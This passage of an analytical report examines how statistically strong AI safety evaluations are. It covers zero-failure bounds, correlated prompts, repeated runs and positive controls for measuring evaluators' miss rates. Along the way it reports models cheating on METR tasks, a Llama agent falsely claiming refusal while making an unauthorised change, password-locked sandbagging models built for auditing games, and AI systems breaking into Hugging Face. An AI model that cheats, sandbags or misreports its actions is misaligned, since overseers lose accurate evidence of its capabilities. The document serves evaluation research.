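Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas also criticise the usual error rates. Their review of firearms studies, *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (2020), proposes a common way to calculate the rates for laboratories and courts. In a Q&A about the review, published by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, they urge courts to ask how likely the items are to share a source, given the examiner's answer. In Guyll and colleagues' data, 85% of the inconclusive answers were for pairs from different guns. Swofford and colleagues object that such percentages depend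 on the mix of pairs the researchers chose, which in that study was about half same-gun and half different-gun. The percentages in a two-by-three table don't have this problem, because each row has its own total.

Swofford and colleagues also offer a partial answer to Dror and Scurich's worry about examiners who avoid decisions. An inconclusive answer can be appropriate or inappropriate under the laboratory's written procedure, even though it is neither correct nor incorrect. If the procedure calls for an identification when certain features agree, an examiner who sees that they agree and answers "inconclusive" has violated it. This check works only if the laboratory's written criteria are detailed enough for someone else to apply.

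### When a model cheats

AI evaluators face the same problem when they score individual tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model gets the expected result by cheating, the attempt is neither a genuine success nor an ordinary failure.

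In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The estimate was lowest when cheating received no credit and highest when it received full credit. If the capability threshold had been 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would have determined whether the model exceeded it. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures would be weak evidence even without the cheating.

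How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do long engineering projects properly should give no credit for cheating. One who is worried about hacking should look at how the model cheated, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. As with inconclusive answers, evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing separate counts of clean successes, failures and cheating attempts.

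### Precautionary verdicts

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The "cannot rule out" verdict on Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026 was similar but short-lived, and it concerned the higher Critical level.

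Anthropic had taken the same approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model passed the relevant weapons threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic reached a more definite verdict in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The finding about attackers tells readers much more about the model than "below the threshold" does.

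Unlike a forensic "inconclusive", a precautionary verdict leads to the same safeguards as a positive finding. It can be the right decision even if the model is probably below the threshold. Suppose missing a dangerous model does *M* units of harm and needlessly restricting a safe one does *C*. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, precaution is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless restriction, precaution is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1%.

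To illustrate the effect on error rates with invented numbers, suppose a developer evaluates 100 models, 20 of which are over a threshold.

| Verdict | 20 models over the threshold | 80 models below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the threshold | 10 | 2 |
| Cannot rule out | 8 | 38 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 40 |

If the developer counts only wrong definite verdicts as errors, it can report a miss rate of 10% (2 of 20) and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% (2 of 80). Precaution has protected the public from the eight dangerous models in the middle row, if the safeguards work. But the developer has also restricted 40 of the 80 safe models, so the false-alarm rate is 50% for people affected by the restrictions.

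The "cannot rule out" verdict in the middle row also provides very little information about a model. Eight of the 46 models that received it, or 17%, are over the threshold, compared with 20% before any testing. A developer that gave this verdict to all 100 models would never make a definite error, like the imaginary examiner who always answers "inconclusive".

Precautionary verdicts are also hard to prove wrong, because even if a model later turns out to lack the capability, the developer never claimed the model had it. Developers could make these verdicts easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would justify "cannot rule out" and what further tests would settle the matter. They could also publish how many models received each verdict and how many uncertain verdicts they later resolved.

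## How much does a test without a single failure prove?

Houston's firearms examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns. AI evaluators get similar results when a model answers hundreds of dangerous requests without once giving harmful help. A result with no failures is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with higher rates, up to a limit that depends on the number of independent trials.

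### The zero-failure limit

Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability *p* each time someone makes a dangerous request. The chance of one harmless response is 1 − *p*. If the responses are independent, the chance of *n* harmless responses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is PCAST's formula for fingerprint errors with the number of errors set to zero. When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

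| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 gets this result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 12% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still give harmful help about once in every 174 such requests. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 more often than not, yet it would give about 1,000 harmful responses to a million such requests.

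For Houston's 143 comparisons, the upper limit on the false-identification rate is 2.1%. If we drop the 106 inconclusive answers, only 37 comparisons remain and the upper limit rises to 7.8%.

PCAST preferred upper limits out of caution, but some statisticians object to relying on them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this caution can backfire when someone uses the limit in a later calculation. The paper argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", that is, to state what was already known about the rate and update it with the new data.

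*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the estimate becomes even more pessimistic when analysts add several limits together. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to 520 requests in each of ten categories. Adding the ten limits of 0.57% gives a user who makes one request in each category up to a 5.7% chance of getting harmful help. But the evaluators have in effect tried that set of ten requests 520 times without a harmful response, so the correct limit for the whole set is still 0.57%.

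### How much should a clean result change a decision?

An upper limit does not tell a developer how far a clean result should reduce its concern. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, answers this with a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the chance of a clean result from a dangerous model with the chance of one from an acceptable model. In most of the examples, the acceptable model gives harmful responses half as often as the dangerous one. If the dangerous model's rate is *p*, the ratio for *n* clean trials is

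[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 trials and a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that to about 7%. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower it to no less than about 44%.

Kaur uses the formula to calculate how many clean trials evaluators need:

| What the clean result must achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
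| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Give the dangerous model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The arithmetic is right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 0.9995, so 1,386 clean trials cut the odds almost exactly in half.

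The row a developer should use depends on how bad a mistake would be and how dangerous the model seemed before the test. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only if the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, that takes 915 clean trials starting from even odds, or 478 starting from a 10% chance of danger.

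In the preprint, Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a result with no failures can't halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises evaluators to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that the rate for any weapons category is that low, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

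The boundary depends on how many trials evaluators can run. With a million trials, it would be about 1 in 720,000. For agent tasks that take hours each, evaluators might manage only 1,000 trials, and the boundary would be about 1 in 720. Evaluators need only about half as many trials if the acceptable model used for comparison never gives harmful help, rather than giving it half as often as the unacceptable model.

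Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The preprint's contribution is to work out the consequences for AI evaluations. Its results assume that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of harm, and that the scoring rule stays fixed. They apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones.

The scorer must catch the harmful responses too. If it notices only half of them, the upper limit on the true rate doubles.

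### One harmful response, and comparisons between models

The preprint also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. This is true in a narrow sense but easy to misread. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful responses, and one with a 0.5% rate would give two or three. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more. Kaur finds that a single harmful response in 520 trials is evidence of safety whenever the harm rate defined as dangerous is above about 0.27%.

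At 1 in 1,000, one harmful response multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a test with none multiplies them by 0.77. But this comparison assumes that half the dangerous rate is acceptable. If one harmful response could contribute to a catastrophe, a developer may not accept either rate.

Comparing two models takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparison with an already cleared model as the easiest way to clear a new one. Yet Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it only 22.6% of the time. Finding no significant difference on a test that small is therefore weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one.

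### Why related prompts count for less

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of an unrelated request. In the extreme case, all prompts from the same template get the same result. A benchmark with 500 prompts from 20 templates would then amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound on the harm rate after a test with no failures would be 13.9% instead of 0.6%.

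The correlation is usually weaker than that. Survey statisticians adjust for it with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

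With families as large as 25 prompts, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family gives a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 500 prompts therefore count as about 147 independent ones.

Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide for tests with no failures, because the design effect describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no harm. With 147 trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 2.0%. A beta-binomial model, the kind Monson and colleagues used to let error rates differ between firearms examiners, gives about 1.2% for the same families and correlation. Both limits are well above 0.6%, but they differ enough that evaluators should say which method they used.

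Several responses to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful result. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

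### Why one run per task is too few

Testing a new prompt usually improves an estimate of the overall harm rate more than rerunning an old one, but measuring how reliably a model behaves on a particular task requires repeated runs.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly in simulated business software. In one task, the agent had to stop before making a change that needed a board's approval. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state and recorded any unauthorised change as damage, whatever the agent had written about its actions.

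Claude Opus 4.6 did the task correctly in 27 of 32 runs and caused damage in the other five. An evaluator who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage, and one who ran it four times would have had a slightly more than even chance. An evaluator would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the damage below 5%.

The figure of 18 is uncertain because five damaging runs in 32 are consistent with a true damage rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. The number of runs needed could therefore be between 8 and about 55.

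Khurdi tested nine models in 2,128 runs and found no task on which a model caused damage every time. One run of each task would be enough to find any that always led to damage. In the preregistered part of the study, five combinations of model and task produced damage, but none did so on every run. By the zero-failure formula, up to 45.1% of such combinations could still cause damage every time.

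The study can't show how common unpredictable damage is in ordinary work, because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time. The Claude runs were also exploratory, not preregistered. Even so, if a task has a damage rate near 16%, a single run will usually miss the damage.

The database checks also mattered because, in 12 of 16 runs, one Llama model wrote that it had refused the change while making it. A scorer that read only the model's messages would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

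Three runs per task are not much better than one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three samples for 81.7% of its prompt-model combinations. For any one of those combinations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a single response matched the majority of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it on 95%. But the majority is a poor standard for judging dangerous help. If 8 of 20 responses to a prompt are harmful, the majority is safe, yet someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

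Evaluators can use fewer runs by analysing all the tasks together. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the whole benchmark, so that results on some tasks inform the estimates for others. With five trials per task, its estimates tracked those from 80 trials. This should help most with questions about the benchmark as a whole. If one unusual task is dangerous and its five runs happen to produce no failures, pooling it with safer tasks won't reveal the danger.

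### What current guidance asks for

A RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warned that evaluations without enough statistical power could miss real capabilities and exaggerate others. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, addressed this problem in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends running several trials per question, calculating in advance how many questions a test needs, and reporting the uncertainty of the results. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

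However, the guidance covers only automated tests and leaves out red-teaming, agent tasks and human uplift trials, which supply much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities.

In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guide to automated benchmarks. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers objected that the draft treated repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who run each task five times, want repetition to be a basic requirement. They point out that two agents can have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can work on the tasks an agent always fails, but unpredictable failures are much harder to guard against.

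In February 2026, NIST followed with *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report on how to analyse benchmark results. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without any clear difference on the wider set.

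NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. In data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions.

The method can also help evaluators decide whether to add questions or runs. The AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Their results on the word problems varied less from run to run but more from question to question. To get a more precise estimate, an evaluator should therefore favour extra questions for the word problems and extra runs for the logic questions.

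### Rare harm and missing capability

A developer that gets a clean result may claim that harmful help will be rare, or that the model can't provide it at all, and these claims need different evidence.

More trials can support the claim that harm is rare, because that claim is about a rate. But a low rate may not be low enough when attackers can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

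The claim that a model lacks a capability covers every prompt, tool and training method that might bring it out, so repeating a weak test does little to support the claim. Evaluators could have repeated GPT-4 Turbo's original buffer overflow test any number of times without learning what the model could do with Project Naptime's scaffolding.

A single reproduced success can establish that the model has the capability. Kaur explains that the strength of this evidence depends on how often the procedure reports a false success. If that happens 1% of the time, a reported success can multiply the odds that the model has the capability by about 100.

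To support a claim that a capability is missing, evaluators need a search that would probably have found it. Suppose an expert red-teaming campaign gets harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign then has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

This is the miss rate divided by the specificity, so the same two error rates that apply to a verdict also determine how much evidence a failed search provides. Kaur calculates that if the dangerous rate were 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence.

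An unsuccessful campaign is weak evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign succeeds about as often against acceptable models as against dangerous ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable models. It then fails against 10% of dangerous models and 15% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign is only two-thirds as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one. These percentages are invented. Estimating real ones would require models known to have the capability (positive controls) and models known to be acceptable.

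A campaign in which an expert adapts each message to the last reply counts as one trial, however many messages the expert sends, because the messages are not independent. For a second trial, someone must start again without using what the first campaign found.

### What developers report

Outsiders can make these calculations only if developers publish the necessary counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly related results were correlated. The review was preliminary, and its newest document dated from May 2025, so it does not cover more recent system cards.

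Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and harm category. For the benchmark of 500 prompts in 20 families, the main entries might look like this:

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
| --- | --- |
| Harm category | Help with writing ransomware |
| Procedure and unit of trial | Fixed prompts, one response to each |
| Harmful responses | 0 of 500 |
| Prompts per family and correlation | 25 per family, correlation 0.1 |
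| Upper limit if prompts are independent | 0.6% |
| Upper limit allowing for families | 1.2% |
| Success rate on models known to be dangerous | Not measured |
| Success rate on models known to be acceptable | Not measured |
| Claim | At 95% confidence, the harm rate on similar prompts is at most 1.2% |

The full template also includes the test's power, the standard of evidence and the costs used to set it, and results on reworded prompts and new kinds of attack. Before testing, developers should set the smallest difference they want to detect, so that they can't choose an easier target after seeing the results.

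Kaur says developers already hold all the data the template requires. That is plausible for the counts but doubtful for the success rates on known models, which the preprint itself describes as hard to estimate. A developer without those rates can still publish an upper limit for its test prompts, but it can't say how strongly an unsuccessful search counts against the capability.

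## Can an evaluator's miss rate be measured on models whose capabilities are known?

Failing to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model lacks it unless the same search usually finds the capability when it is present. Evaluators could measure how often their search misses by running it on models whose capabilities are already known, much as forensic researchers give examiners bullets from known guns. Researchers have begun to build such models, but only a few, and with traits far less dangerous than a weapons capability.

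### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a sample, or in this case a model, known to have the property a test is meant to detect. To measure a miss rate, an organiser would give evaluators a set of such models without revealing what they are. The evaluators would test them as they would before a real release decision, with the same staff, time, tools, elicitation and rule for turning results into a verdict. The share of these models that they clear is their miss rate.

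The organiser would also mix in negative controls, models known to lack the capability. The share of these that evaluators flag is their false-alarm rate. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how AI produces false positives in science, stresses that a negative control must go through the whole procedure, including any selection of results. If evaluators try five elicitation methods on a suspect model and report the best score, but try only one on the control, the suspect model will look more capable than it is.

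Evaluators need to know how often searches succeed against dangerous models and how often they succeed against acceptable ones. As the last section explained, a failed search is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if the first rate is much higher than the second. Kaur calculates that if red-teaming campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failures are weaker evidence than a single failure when the rates are 90% and 10%.

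### A blind search for hidden capabilities

Training a model to build weapons just to have a positive control would be reckless, so researchers hide a harmless capability instead. They train a model to do badly on certain tests unless its input contains a trigger such as a password. The researchers use the password to measure the model's true capability, and the evaluators test the model without it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) uses these password-locked models to study whether evaluators can bring out a hidden capability.

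In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked whether evaluators can tell which models are hiding capabilities. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. Cedar underperformed on many tests by imitating a much smaller model, and Oak did so only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

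The other three models were benign, but the red team tried to make them look suspicious. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed larger than it was.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct solutions. The team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more to catch a sandbagger, and at 50% or less to clear a benign model.

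| Model | Truth | Team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Even its success with Oak was partly luck, because it put a 75% probability on Oak sandbagging in the hacking exercises, which was correct, but a higher probability, 92%, on Oak sandbagging in a set of reasoning puzzles, which was wrong.

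Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single blue team. The team missed one of two sandbaggers, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5% (a 90% confidence interval). The false alarms are more informative. The team flagged all three benign models in phase one, which implies a false-alarm rate of at least 37% at 95% confidence, though only for benign models designed to look suspicious.

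These figures measure how well the team detected sandbagging, but a release decision depends on what the model can do, which may be easier to establish. In tests the researchers completed after the game, training on a single correct solution restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. An evaluator who did this would get the right capability score without learning whether the model had been sandbagging. Training also raised the scores of some benign models, which misleads an evaluator looking for sandbaggers but matters less to one estimating what a determined user could get out of the model. Training on solutions to other tasks did not work, so evaluators would need a correct solution to the kind of task they are worried about.

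Asking a model whether it sandbags takes much less work, but the answers can mislead. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to known sandbaggers, including Cedar and Oak, and to five ordinary models. Three of the ordinary models made no false confessions, but Llama 3.3 70B made three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed, for example, that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model during evaluations. This was true of Cedar, which the red team had built from Llama 3.3 70B. The same confession from Cedar would therefore have been poor evidence of sandbagging, because the original model made it too.

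### Audits that an AI agent can repeat

Once the organisers of a blind game reveal the answers, the same people can't play again with the same models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human team with an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of the last. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each behaviour, and trained the models not to confess.

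In each audit, the agent questioned a model, used any extra tools the researchers had provided, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool set. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts.

Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, so its miss rate was about 49% for the easiest group and 78% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like future frontier models. They recommend testing auditing tools on many types of planted model, because a tool that works on one type can fail on another.

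These miss rates are for behaviours, not dangerous capabilities, and the test was lenient because the agent had ten guesses. The test also produced no false-alarm rate, because every model had something to find, but false leads were still a problem. One tool was supposed to make the models more honest, but they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

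Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used answers from many models to estimate how hard each question in a safety benchmark was. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. They fixed the false-alarm rate in advance by setting the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. When they instructed models to be unusually cautious on only some of the questions, the method caught at least 80% of these models.

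If all 171 models were behaving normally, a flag multiplies the odds of this kind of sandbagging by at least eight, and the absence of a flag cuts them to less than a quarter. But the benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so these rates don't apply to tests of what a model can do. The method is also less suited to detecting a model that underperforms evenly on every question, since its answers can still form a plausible pattern. To detect such a model, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare its score with an earlier estimate of its ability, which evaluators don't have for a new model.

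*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares five planted models, which have behaviours such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, to five matched controls without them. The researchers trained only some of each model's parameters on examples of the behaviour, and it became widespread sooner in the planted models than in their controls. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, but for laziness it was widest at 10% to 50%. An evaluator facing a new model has no matched control and doesn't know which behaviour to expect. They would have to choose the share of parameters and the cut-off beforehand, and the method would probably do worse.

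### Do planted capabilities resemble natural ones?

A detection rate measured on planted models applies to real ones only if real capabilities are about as hard to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 planted models with that of the models they came from, and the differences revealed what the planted training had been about. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would leave weaker, more scattered traces, so methods that examine a model's internals may do much better on planted models than on natural ones. Minder and colleagues suggest mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the planted training.

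*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure how natural a planted model is. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study.) One test measures how accurately a classifier can distinguish the planted model's written reasoning from the original model's. If the planted model were perfectly natural, the classifier's accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The test assumes that a realistic model would mostly resemble the original, which may not be true if a capability emerges gradually during training.

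Artificial sandbaggers could also be harder to catch than natural ones. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without reasoning about it, so their transcripts contained no plan to find. A model that wrote out its plan to underperform might be easier to catch, but it might also adapt to the evaluators' methods, which Cedar and Oak could not do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore a password-locked capability more easily than one a model withholds strategically.

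Password-locked models also represent only one cause of misses. Another is inadequate tools, as with GPT-4 Turbo. To measure these misses, an organiser could give evaluators a model from which others have already got much better results using better tools, and see how close the evaluators get on their own. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would also make good positive controls for a cyber evaluation, because the break-in showed, independently of any test score, what they could do. The organiser would have to keep evaluators from recognising them, which is difficult with famous models.

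### How many known models would it take?

If evaluators detect the capability in every positive control, the zero-failure formula from the last section gives the highest miss rate compatible with that result, counting each model as one trial.

| Positive controls, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
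| 299 | just under 1% |

If evaluators detect a dangerous capability in all ten of the test models known to have it, their miss rate could still be as high as one in four (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). To bring that limit below 5%, they need to detect the capability in 59 of 59 such models, or in 92 of 93. To show with the same confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 5%, they also need to test 59 models known to lack the capability and raise no false alarms.

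The labour might be affordable. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that pace, 118 models would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. A thorough evaluation of a frontier model takes longer, but a government or an industry body could still pay for it.

Suitable models are much scarcer. Few companies build frontier models, and far fewer than 59 such models have an independently confirmed dangerous capability. Researchers can make dozens of planted variants of one model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but the variants are related, just as prompts from a single template are. If the results for 59 variants had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 58 × 0.1 = 6.8, and the variants would count as about nine independent models. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be roughly 29% instead of 5%.

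The measured miss rate would also describe only how well evaluators did on older models. By the time an organiser has collected enough controls, developers will have moved on to models that have different abilities and may be better at detecting tests.

### Misses just above the threshold

The miss rate also depends on how far the controls are above the capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, on which an AI system has a true level *y*ₜ. Evaluators run tests aimed at different levels and estimate *y*ₜ as the highest level that any test demonstrates. A system can't pass a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

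The function *r*(*y*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the threshold is *y*\* and the system has crossed it, the chance that the evaluators notice is

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests aimed between the threshold and the system's true level. Those are the only tests that can reveal the crossing, because a success on an easier test doesn't show that the system is over the threshold and the system will fail the harder ones. If the sensitivity is 2 at every level, for example, the chance of a miss falls quickly with distance:

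| Distance above the threshold | Chance of a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 5% |

An organiser who used only controls 1.5 units above the threshold would measure a miss rate of 5%, but the same evaluators would miss most systems that had only just crossed it. If there are no tests for more severe dangers, so that the sensitivity is 2 for the first half unit above the threshold and zero beyond that, the formula gives a chance of a miss that never falls below 37%, however capable the system becomes. Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to split their effort between tests close to the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

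Their model leaves out false alarms, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale. They also expect that the tests' sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately. Positive controls, which are models known to be above the danger threshold, would help. If evaluators missed 37% of the controls half a unit above the threshold, the average sensitivity over that range would be 2. But nobody has defined a unit of danger, so for now organisers could at best sort controls into groups such as "barely over" and "far over" and report a miss rate for each.

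### Misses that come to light later

If someone gets a cleared model that hasn't changed since its evaluation to do a dangerous task the threshold covered, the clearance was a miss. Such cases show evaluators what they overlooked, but they are a poor basis for a miss rate because many misses may never be discovered.

Suppose evaluators correctly flagged eight models as having a dangerous capability, and users later found it in two models the evaluators had cleared. The apparent miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. If three more cleared models have the capability and nobody has found it, the true rate is 5 in 13, or 38%. The FBI's claim of one mistaken fingerprint match in 11 million had the same weakness, because it counted only the errors that had been discovered.

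Developers and outside researchers can find mistakes without waiting for users to find them, by checking the scoring and reading the logs, which are the full records of what an agent saw and did during a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects cases where such checks revealed that a score was too low. A scoring bug in a set of tasks run by METR led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

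The researchers also examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests about flights. They measured how often an agent completed a task in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate this rate by nearly 50%.

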